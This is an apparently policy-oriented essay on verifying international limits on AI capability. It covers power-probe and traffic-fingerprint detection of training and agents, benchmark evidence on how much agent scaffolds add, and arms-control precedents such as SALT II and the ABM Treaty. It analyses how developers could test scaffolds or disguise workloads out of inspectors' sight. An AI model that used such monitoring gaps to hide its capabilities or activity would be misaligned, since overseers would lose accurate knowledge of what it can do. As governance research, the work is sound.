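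Even a perfect classifier would label scaffold tests as inference, which these experiments treat as permitted. One of Kimpson's results comes a little closer to detecting a change of scaffold. When the reference recordings covered only text generation, the monitor flagged every recording of a model processing a prompt. A power probe can therefore distinguish processing a prompt from generating text. A scaffold that sends longer histories changes the balance between the two, but a customer pasting in a long document has the same effect.

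The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two could become harder to separate as their designs converge and as developers get more capability from computation during inference.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about agents

Network sensors can detect more about a running agent. Most AI services send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, and an observer can record the size and timing of each piece even when the traffic is encrypted. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper such as an internet provider could use these patterns to find conversations on one topic, the legality of money laundering.

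The researchers put 100 versions of the question to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then estimated how well a classifier would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 of the models, it could pick out up to a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to their messages. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect.

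Agents also search the web, call tools and wait for results, which gives their traffic more structure than chat traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a classifier for traffic between users and agents. It was 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 known agents was in use, and 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five types of behaviour the agent was carrying out.

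Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked together. They used the traffic to identify which of ten categories of task a team was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. All the agents used the same small model, so differences between models could not explain the result.

The most detailed recordings are in *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which matched the traffic of 3,114 agent runs, about 33 megabytes per run on average, with the agents' own logs. In one example with Claude Code, bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step. A web search produced mostly traffic to the model's provider, because the provider runs the search. Fetching a particular page also produced a look-up of the site's address and a download.

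Li and colleagues then tried 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. The best one was 72.7% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of task an agent was doing. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but calling every run harmless would also have scored 90%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

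Agent traffic may not be especially revealing compared with traffic from other software. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) used the same method to sort agent traffic and traffic between the components of ordinary cloud services into nine classes each. The method scored 0.66 for agents and 0.92 for the cloud services, compared with 0.11 by chance.

### Where the sensor must sit and what it must know

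The observers in these experiments were close to the user. Zhang and colleagues placed the observer between the user and the agent, while Li and colleagues recorded traffic on the machines that ran the agents. A foreign state would need to intercept traffic at a similar point, usually inside the country it was monitoring. It would also have to separate one agent's messages from other traffic, which Pouryousef and colleagues assume the observer can already do.

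Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a network sensor cannot show which program opened a connection, and that it misses models running on the user's own computer. Their detector, meant for companies whose staff use unapproved agents, runs on the computer itself. Even there, behaviour alone does not identify an agent, because many administrators' scripts also hold a connection to a remote service and run commands.

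Canale and Soulis tested detection methods on "behavioural twins", programs that act like agents but connect to a service without AI. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Canale and Soulis's own detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. It used a catalogue of 39 known tools and 184 entries for AI services, and was tested on only one workstation.

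Traffic classifiers also need prior knowledge, in the form of data on each agent they identify. Zhang and colleagues trained AgentPrint on labelled recordings of each of the 50 agents, using prompts designed to bring out the agent's main function. *FP-Agent* (2026) presents a system that recognises AI agents as they browse the web, but the system can identify a new agent as a distinct one only after someone has collected data on it. An inspector would have no such data on an agent that a developer was building in secret. AgentPrint still recognised most of its 50 agents when unfamiliar ones were also present, but an inspector could not learn from that result what the unfamiliar ones can do.

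The recordings also go out of date. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026), the F1 score of the best classifier for identifying websites from encrypted traffic fell from 0.972 to 0.754 in six months as the sites changed. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Recordings of agents may go out of date differently, but some agent scaffolds change several times a week.

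This ageing suggests that a new scaffold could leave some trace in network traffic. The choice of tools, the order of calls and the length of the history all affect the size and timing of messages, so someone who recorded the same agent's traffic for months might notice a shift. But a new model, a different mix of tasks or a change at the provider could cause a similar shift, and none of these shifts would show whether the agent had become more capable.

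These studies did not test whether an observer could detect a new version of a scaffold. Pouryousef and colleagues came close, since they ran their teams with and without a central planner, which is a difference in scaffold, but they tried to identify the task rather than whether a team had a planner.

The table gives the main results at each level of detail, from a whole building to a change in one agent's software.

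| What the inspector wants to identify | Instrument and position | Knowledge needed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A building | Satellite camera | Approximate location, often from news or permits | Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of world AI computing capacity |
| Its power | Satellite camera | Type of cooling equipment | Within a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of estimates |
| Training or inference | Current probe on a chip's power cables | Labelled recordings | 97% accuracy on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
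| Training or other work | Sensors built into the chip | Labelled recordings and proof that readings are genuine | 98.2% accuracy, 43–87% in the hardest disguised cases (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| A large training run | Meter on the building's power input | Usual range of training rhythms | At least 96% of undisguised cases, in simulation (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| A running agent | Traffic recorder between user and agent | Labelled recordings of that agent | 86.7% accuracy among 50 known agents (Zhang and colleagues) |
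| A change of scaffold | Possibly a traffic recorder near the user | Recordings from before and after the change | Not tested |

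## Experiments that change only the scaffold

The lack of a physical trace would matter little if scaffolds added little to what an agent can do. Researchers can test this by giving one model the same tasks in two scaffolds and comparing the scores. The published gaps range from no measurable difference to almost 50 percentage points.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to put such gains on a common scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways of improving a model after its initial training. Five extra points on a mathematics test may be harder to achieve than five on a reading test, so they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

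```
1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score, p.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C
```

One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. With these tools it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute as training Toolformer, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

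Most of the improvements reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Teaching a model to use an improvement typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

Toolformer's developers retrained the model, though, so its weights changed. Four of the techniques leave the weights alone and belong entirely to the scaffold:

| Technique | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
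|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Puts a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain of thought | Asks the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| Tree of thoughts | Searches among several lines of reasoning | Too little data to estimate | 100 times higher |
| LATS agent | Acts, remembers and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on one set of programming tasks | About 80 times higher |

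If a gain of 10 applied to every task, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would perform like one trained with 10^25. But many of these techniques help in only one domain, whereas extra training tends to improve a model at most things. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any one estimate.

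The figures are also dated. Guo and colleagues describe how developers have begun to train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, so a scaffold that supplies these abilities may add less to a 2026 model than it did to one from 2023.

### Comparisons with large gaps

Recent experiments usually report the scaffold's effect in percentage points rather than compute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the largest gaps. Several come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many models in the same few scaffolds. Its tasks included a small selection from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the selected tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for software repair, and 34% in the project's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved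 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was almost 48 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds.

On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-Agent and 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the difference between Opus and any of its closest rivals in the standard scaffold, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other.

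Another large gap appeared in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that humans can solve completely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the test's organiser, whose results Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%. The 30-point gap is the effect of the whole adapted setup, which may differ from the standard one in more than its scaffold.

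Public scores like these often come from different teams with different budgets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, testing each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had long tool descriptions and no way to shorten its history, retry a failed call or check the work. The improved one had shorter tool descriptions, shortened its history and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

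| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |

Changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 5 points at most. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models are of similar strength.

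### Comparisons with small gaps

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the scaffold matters less. Dan and colleagues ran three models with publicly available weights in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Only the scores of Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied much with the scaffold, from 84.1% to 91.6%. Across all attempts, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, and the choice of model explained 2.7%.

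Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed to check whether a new scaffold made more difference than a rerun. Most comparisons lack this control, which is needed because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, treating the 45 hardest tasks separately.

On the hard tasks, two runs of an unchanged agent typically disagreed on about 13% of the tasks. Two runs in different scaffolds also disagreed on about 13%, and two runs with different models disagreed on about 26%. Each scaffold came first with two of the models, and with the seventh model, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first. Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points.

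A sample of 45 tasks could hide real differences. Liu and Han calculated that, with that many tasks, a 13-point difference between two scaffolds would be statistically significant only about half the time. They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, which gave more precise results. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on those tasks was 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

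Both experiments used single repairs, many of which are easy for current models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses longer jobs that leave more room for improvement. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request, and nobody tells it whether that code was right. With the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, ten models completed an average of 51% of the chains.

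Cuadron and Gupta then tried four of the models in three larger scaffolds: Codex, OpenHands and Pi. None of the models completed more chains than they had in mini-SWE-agent, and they often completed fewer. They mostly failed at the same requests.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, which kept the variance between models low, and built a minimal scaffold that lacked common features. They found 7.8 times as much variance between scaffolds as between models. Dan and colleagues compared working products and included one clearly weaker model. They found about nine times as much variance between models as between scaffolds.

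The 0.3% may also understate a scaffold's effect, because most of the variance in single outcomes comes from the tasks and from chance. Suppose one scaffold solves 60% of tasks and another solves 50%. The average is 55%, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each scaffold is 0.05 from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is 0.05², or 0.0025. A ten-point improvement would therefore explain only 1% of the variance.

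A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can by itself create a large gap in scores. Liu and Han cite a study of five scaffolds with one model in which the scores spanned 27.4 points. With the same model, one of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one, a difference of 54 points.

Liu and Han found a similar fault in their own data. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. The model's replies sometimes exceeded the length limit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. A few lines of code might recover part of the loss, although raising the limit on the affected tasks improved scores too little to rule out chance.

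The effect is also larger on harder tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 on the easier ones. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores are so close to 100% that a better scaffold can add little. On the benchmark's 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of 22 points compared with 7.5 on the full set.

A scaffold can even do the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable database. The test's scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Two frontier models scored 97.5, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8. The original scoring was also faulty because it never compared the records with the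 correct ones. After the researchers fixed the scoring and gave the decisions back to the model, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1 and two older open models scored zero. A developer can build a lot of ability into a scaffold this way, but only for tasks that programmers already know how to automate.

Using more tokens can raise an agent's score, as it did for the LATS agent at 80 times the running cost, but often it doesn't. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, while the number of tasks solved did not differ detectably. They also cite a test of command-line work in which the same model scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

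### The gain over the best existing scaffold

A wide spread between scaffolds shows how much a developer can lose by choosing a bad one. For verification, it matters more how far a secret new scaffold could outperform the best one available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 34 points in the general-purpose scaffold, but a developer trying to raise its score would start from the 68% it reached in SWE-Agent.

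The results of Dan and colleagues and of Liu and Han allow a rough comparison of the two quantities. The existing scaffold in the table is mini-SWE-agent, which is free and very simple. The first three rows are from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and the rest from the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Spread between best and worst scaffold | Best alternative compared with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
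| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 points | +0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| Inkling | 7.5 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.2 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 | +2.0 |

Scores differ by up to 9 points between scaffolds, but no alternative beats mini-SWE-agent by more than 2. The main exception in these experiments is OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

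Years of product development have therefore added little to these scores beyond what a simple loop achieves with the same model. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, the number of hard repairs it solved changed by at most one. They also report that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with a fixed model and found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled.

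These results all concern software repair, the task for which developers have tuned both models and scaffolds most heavily. The products also do things that the tests don't measure, such as asking the user for permission. On the less familiar tasks of ARC-AGI-3, an adapted setup scored 30 points higher than the standard one.

### Automated search for better scaffolds

A developer could have a model search for improvements on the public scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps a collection of agents. In each round, it has a model rewrite one agent's code, tests the new version and adds it to the collection. The model's weights stay fixed. After 80 rounds, the system's score on tasks from SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000 in model use.

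If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that money would pay for about 33 of them for the two weeks, enough to require registration under the draft treaty. As with manual testing, the developer could use a commercial service instead.

The starting agent had only basic tools, so part of the 30-point gain came from catching up with scaffolds that already existed. Later searches have started from higher scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that one, called AHE, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. They describe AHE's gains elsewhere as "double-digit", but this one is 7.3 points, or 10.5% of the starting score. They also list a score of 76.4% on the same benchmark for Meta-Harness, another search over scaffold code, but give no starting score.

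People can make similar gains by hand. The software company LangChain raised a fixed model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompts, adding code between the model and its tools, and checking the results. The tuned scaffold scored lower with a different model. Some improvements found by a search or an engineer may therefore suit only one model, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that AHE's scaffolds also helped models from other families.

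Chance can make a search look more successful than it is. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores of ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If a search tried 80 equally good versions, the highest score would typically be about 3.6 points above the average. A developer has to retest the top-scoring version on new tasks to find out how much of the gain is real.

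Small gains also take many test runs to confirm. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference four times in five. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 2,800 attempts per version, or just over four rounds of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The 100 rounds a month assumed in the earlier energy estimate would cover about 20 such changes. A developer whose scaffold was already good would need more and more testing, and so more chip time, for each further gain.

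### Small models on ordinary computers

The largest relative gains in recent experiments come from models that run on a laptop. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models with one to nine billion weights. Wang and Huang compared it with three open-source scaffolds on 18 tasks that involve producing files, using four models, for a total of 288 runs. Mingbird's average score was 0.886 out of 1, and the others scored 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, which has about two billion weights, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the next best scaffold scored 0.271.

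The small model often stopped early in the other scaffolds. Of its 54 runs there, 31 scored zero, and 53 ended within two minutes although the limit was at least ninety minutes. Mingbird checks the working folder and does not let the model finish if the files are missing or wrong. In a separate experiment on 18 new tasks, turning off five of its six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Adding the same instruction to the task description did not make up for the missing checks.

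Wang and Huang compared their own scaffold, Mingbird, on Windows with three scaffolds designed mainly for large cloud models and Unix-like systems. Part of the gap therefore comes from Mingbird being the only one made for these conditions. The checks also replace control that a larger model provides for itself, so the result is weak evidence about frontier agents.

Small models are the hardest case for an inspector. Training one takes relatively little compute, many have public weights, and they run on consumer hardware that a register of AI accelerators would omit. Mingbird's core is about 12,000 lines of Python. But even with a good scaffold, agents built on small models do modest office and programming tasks, which the proposed treaties are not meant to prevent.

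### Whether the gap in verification matters

One objection to a moratorium on large training runs or new data centres is that it would restrict only three of the six layers of AI capability: initial training, post-training and the amount of compute available for inference. On this view, developers could still improve the other three, which are scaffolds, the instructions and documents given to a model, and the tools and data services built for agents.

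A count of layers doesn't show how much each one contributes. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of 45 and the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved an average of 14, a difference of 51 percentage points. Changing the scaffold changed the score by less than 2 points on average. Liu and Han also cite the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where the scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points and the scores of one model in five scaffolds spanned 4.9. In these tests, the model accounts for far more than half of the variation.

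During a moratorium, however, the best model would stay the same, so further progress would have to come from the other layers. The results for the year-old version of Claude Code and the 35 releases of Qwen Code suggest that ordinary product development would improve software repair only a little. The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that less familiar tasks can have much more room for improvement.

The objection relies partly on tools that check an agent's work. If a model succeeds half the time and a reliable checker can recognise success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of eight would succeed more than 99% of the time. Repeated attempts helped less in Cuadron and Gupta's results, because they tended to fail on the same chains. The ten models in their study completed an average of 51% of chains per attempt, but at least one of eight attempts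 succeeded on only 71%.

The scaffold also needs a reliable checker. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge finished code, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. An outside check helped more. After each failed request, the experimenters told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code, which raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. But the verdict came from hidden tests written by the projects' own developers, and the repairs added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain. A scaffold could deliver such a verdict automatically wherever good tests exist. The extra calls would use inference compute, which a limit on data centres could make scarce and an inspector could perhaps monitor.

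The objection is therefore right that a moratorium would not stop scaffold development, but the experiments don't support the claim that scaffolds account for half of capability.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) adopt the opposite view as a working assumption in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they propose a definition of which work should count toward the limit. One of their principles is that activities that use little compute are negligible, so it matters little how the definition classifies them.

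*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows how such a limit might work. Each company would log its chip-hours, sort them by purpose and publish the totals for an auditor to check. In the paper's example, pacing would cut the share used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%.

The assumption is sound for adding up chip-hours. The month of scaffold tests in the earlier estimate would use about 36,000 H100-hours. For a company with a million such chips, that is 0.005% of the monthly total, far below the auditing error of about 6% that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. Putting the tests in the wrong category would therefore not noticeably change the published figures.

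It is less safe as a claim about capability. Dean and Larsen's scheme would count internal model use that supports capabilities research, but it would classify a customer's test of a new scaffold through a commercial service as "serving customers". Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can improve one cheaply after its release.

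How much this matters depends on the aim of the agreement. In most of these experiments, the gains from scaffolds are small compared with the differences between models. While companies keep training better models, a limit on compute could therefore slow progress even if it missed all scaffold work. Scaffold gains would matter more to an agreement that tried to keep agents below a fixed level of dangerous ability, because a gain of a few points might push a model just under the limit past it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that begin below the level identified as hazardous.

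## How earlier treaties dealt with capabilities that could not be seen

A treaty that kept AI agents below a fixed level of ability would limit something inspectors cannot observe directly. Arms-control negotiators have had the same difficulty with missiles, radars, laboratories and drones. Where they could, they regulated a visible step that a state would need to take to gain the forbidden capability.

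| Agreement or proposal | What outsiders could not see | What they could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | How many warheads a missile carried | The most warheads seen in any flight test of that type |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Whether an air-defence system could also stop long-range missiles | Whether the system took part in certain tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The purpose of work in a laboratory | Almost nothing |
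| Autonomous weapons (2013 proposal) | Whether a person or a program chose the target | Sealed records of each attack |

### SALT II: counting warheads by type

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were deploying missiles with several warheads, each able to fly to its own target. Negotiators called these warheads MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. Satellites could count silos but could not see inside a closed missile. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the American position was that neither side could determine how many warheads a missile in the other's silo carried, so each had to assume the largest number it had observed in tests of that missile type.

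SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty limiting strategic offensive arms, made this presumption a rule. If a state had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the state had also tested it with only one warhead. Launchers were counted by type in the same way. Each side could have at most 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs.

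At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the United States could not be sure which launchers held missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). In a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that all 180 launchers there looked like those for the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. US intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said that most of the missiles had no MIRVs. The final treaty counted all 180 launchers as MIRVed, which used up 22% of the Soviet allowance of 820.

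SALT II also prohibited both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than they had tested on it by 1 May 1979. The maximum for the largest Soviet missile was ten. The negotiators anticipated that a missile could perform the manoeuvres for aiming and releasing an extra warhead without releasing one, and that its engineers would still learn much of what they needed to know. The treaty therefore counted these manoeuvres towards the limit, whether or not the missile released a warhead.

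Where a permitted system looked like a restricted one, the treaty could require a state to make them look different. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same make as one of its heavy bombers. It agreed that, within six months of the treaty entering into force, it would give the tankers visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job.

### The telemetry rule

During a test flight, a missile sends measurements of its performance to its engineers by radio. The other side could intercept this telemetry and use it to estimate properties such as the missile's weight. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where encryption "impedes verification of compliance". The treaty did not list the measurements that verification required, so the two sides could disagree about what they were free to hide.

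President Reagan's 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) concluded that Soviet encryption broke the treaty's rule on encryption. It also described a dispute over a new single-warhead missile, the SS-X-25, which the Soviet Union said was a version of an existing missile. Under the treaty, the warhead on such a missile had to make up at least half of the weight the missile could carry, which left little room to add more warheads later. The United States concluded that the SS-X-25 also failed this test, but it had data from only one flight.

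START, the 1991 treaty that followed, banned most encryption of telemetry and required the two sides to exchange recordings.

### How well the counting rule worked

SALT II never formally took effect. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it (*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Atomic Archive), and the Senate never approved it. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway. In 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would exceed them, citing what he called "continuing Soviet noncompliance" (*Two Sticking Points of SALT*, Washington Post, 1986).

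The counting rule caused less trouble. The 1984 report made three complaints under SALT II, about encryption, the SS-X-25 and the possible deployment of another banned missile, but none about the number of launchers with MIRVs. In a statement held by the American Presidency Project, Reagan also complained that the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 5,000 to more than 9,000 since 1979. But he added that even full compliance would have allowed a very substantial further expansion, so the growth is better evidence that the limits were too high than that the counting had failed. Negotiators used the method again in START, which counts each new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads with which it has flown, according to the State Department's text of the treaty.

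An AI agreement could adopt a similar presumption by treating every copy of a model as having the highest ability anyone had recorded for it in any scaffold. Inspectors would then not need to know which scaffold a developer was using. The presumption would be cautious and easy to apply to models that many outsiders can test.

Judging a capability by observed tests would work less well against a developer who wanted to hide an improvement. A military commander would hesitate to rely on a missile that had never flown, and a flight is hard to hide. SALT II fixed the dimensions of a new missile after its 25th launch, or earlier if deployment began sooner, which suggests that negotiators expected a test programme of a few dozen flights. The treaty also named the four areas where the two countries tested these missiles. The month of scaffold tests in the earlier energy estimate involves 64,200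 attempts at a task, on computers that could be anywhere, and only the developer sees the scores. A developer can therefore test a scaffold just as thoroughly without anyone else knowing, so the highest public score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Types are also harder to define for software. Under SALT II, a missile counted as a new type if, for example, its length or launch weight differed by more than 5% from that of existing types. Scaffolds change often, and their size is a poor guide to ability.

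### The ABM Treaty: testing in a forbidden mode

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union could fire at each other. It allowed defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Both kinds of defence use radars and interceptor missiles, and an outside observer could not easily tell how well an air-defence system would work against faster strategic missiles. American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union might upgrade its large air-defence network into a national missile defence.

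According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty not to give other systems the ability to counter strategic missiles and not to test them "in ABM mode". Neither side could measure that ability from outside, but intelligence agencies could look for the tests, because engineers would need many of them to turn an air-defence system into a useful missile defence.

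The treaty did not define a "test in ABM mode", and a dispute soon followed. In 1973 and 1974, US intelligence saw a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system operating during missile-defence tests at the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan. The Soviets might have been practising with it against missiles, or they might have been using it to keep the range safe, a use the United States considered acceptable. American officials raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum for questions about compliance, and the activity stopped shortly afterwards.

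In 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a definition under which an air-defence radar could track a strategic missile without breaking the rule, unless a missile-defence radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. They also promised not to test air-defence and missile-defence equipment together at the same range. After further incidents, they signed another understanding on the treaty in 1985, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* reported without giving its terms. In 1990 the US government still described Soviet radar operations as a probable violation, though it acknowledged that it knew of no breach of the 1978 definition.

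Another dispute was about which target missiles counted as strategic. The Soviet Union tested one air-defence missile against a ballistic missile with a range of about 900 kilometres, and the United States was adapting its Patriot system to stop short-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that the treaty drew no precise line between the defences it limited and those it allowed. Several US agencies considered a target strategic if its range was at least 1,400 kilometres, because that was the shortest range of any missile covered by the SALT agreements.

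In 1997, after 25 years, negotiators agreed on a much higher threshold. According to the Arms Control Association, states could deploy defences with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second, provided they never tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The Clinton administration never submitted the agreement to the Senate, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a wider missile defence.

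A state could also test missile defences against targets other than missiles. A satellite in low orbit moves much like a warhead in mid-flight, and in the 1980s the United States planned to test some missile-defence technology against satellites. Whether such tests complied with the treaty was disputed, but engineers could learn many of the same things from them as from tests against missiles.

Despite these arguments, the rule on tests gave both sides some warning. According to a 1978 US government report, the SA-5 would need much more testing, of a significantly different kind, before it could work as a missile defence. American intelligence could watch for those tests and had years to respond.

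A comparable AI rule might forbid developers from testing agents on cyberattacks or weapons design. It would face the same problem of definition, since a company checking its own defences also has agents attack computer systems. It would also lack the physical difference that eventually allowed negotiators to set numerical limits. Radar can measure a missile's speed, but an agent's test target may be a few files on the developer's own machine. Developers could also find substitutes for the forbidden tests more easily. They could improve a scaffold's memory and error handling on ordinary software repairs, then use the same scaffold for attacks without having run a forbidden test.

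### The Biological Weapons Convention: no system of verification

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful, protective or medical purpose. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and the same tanks can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

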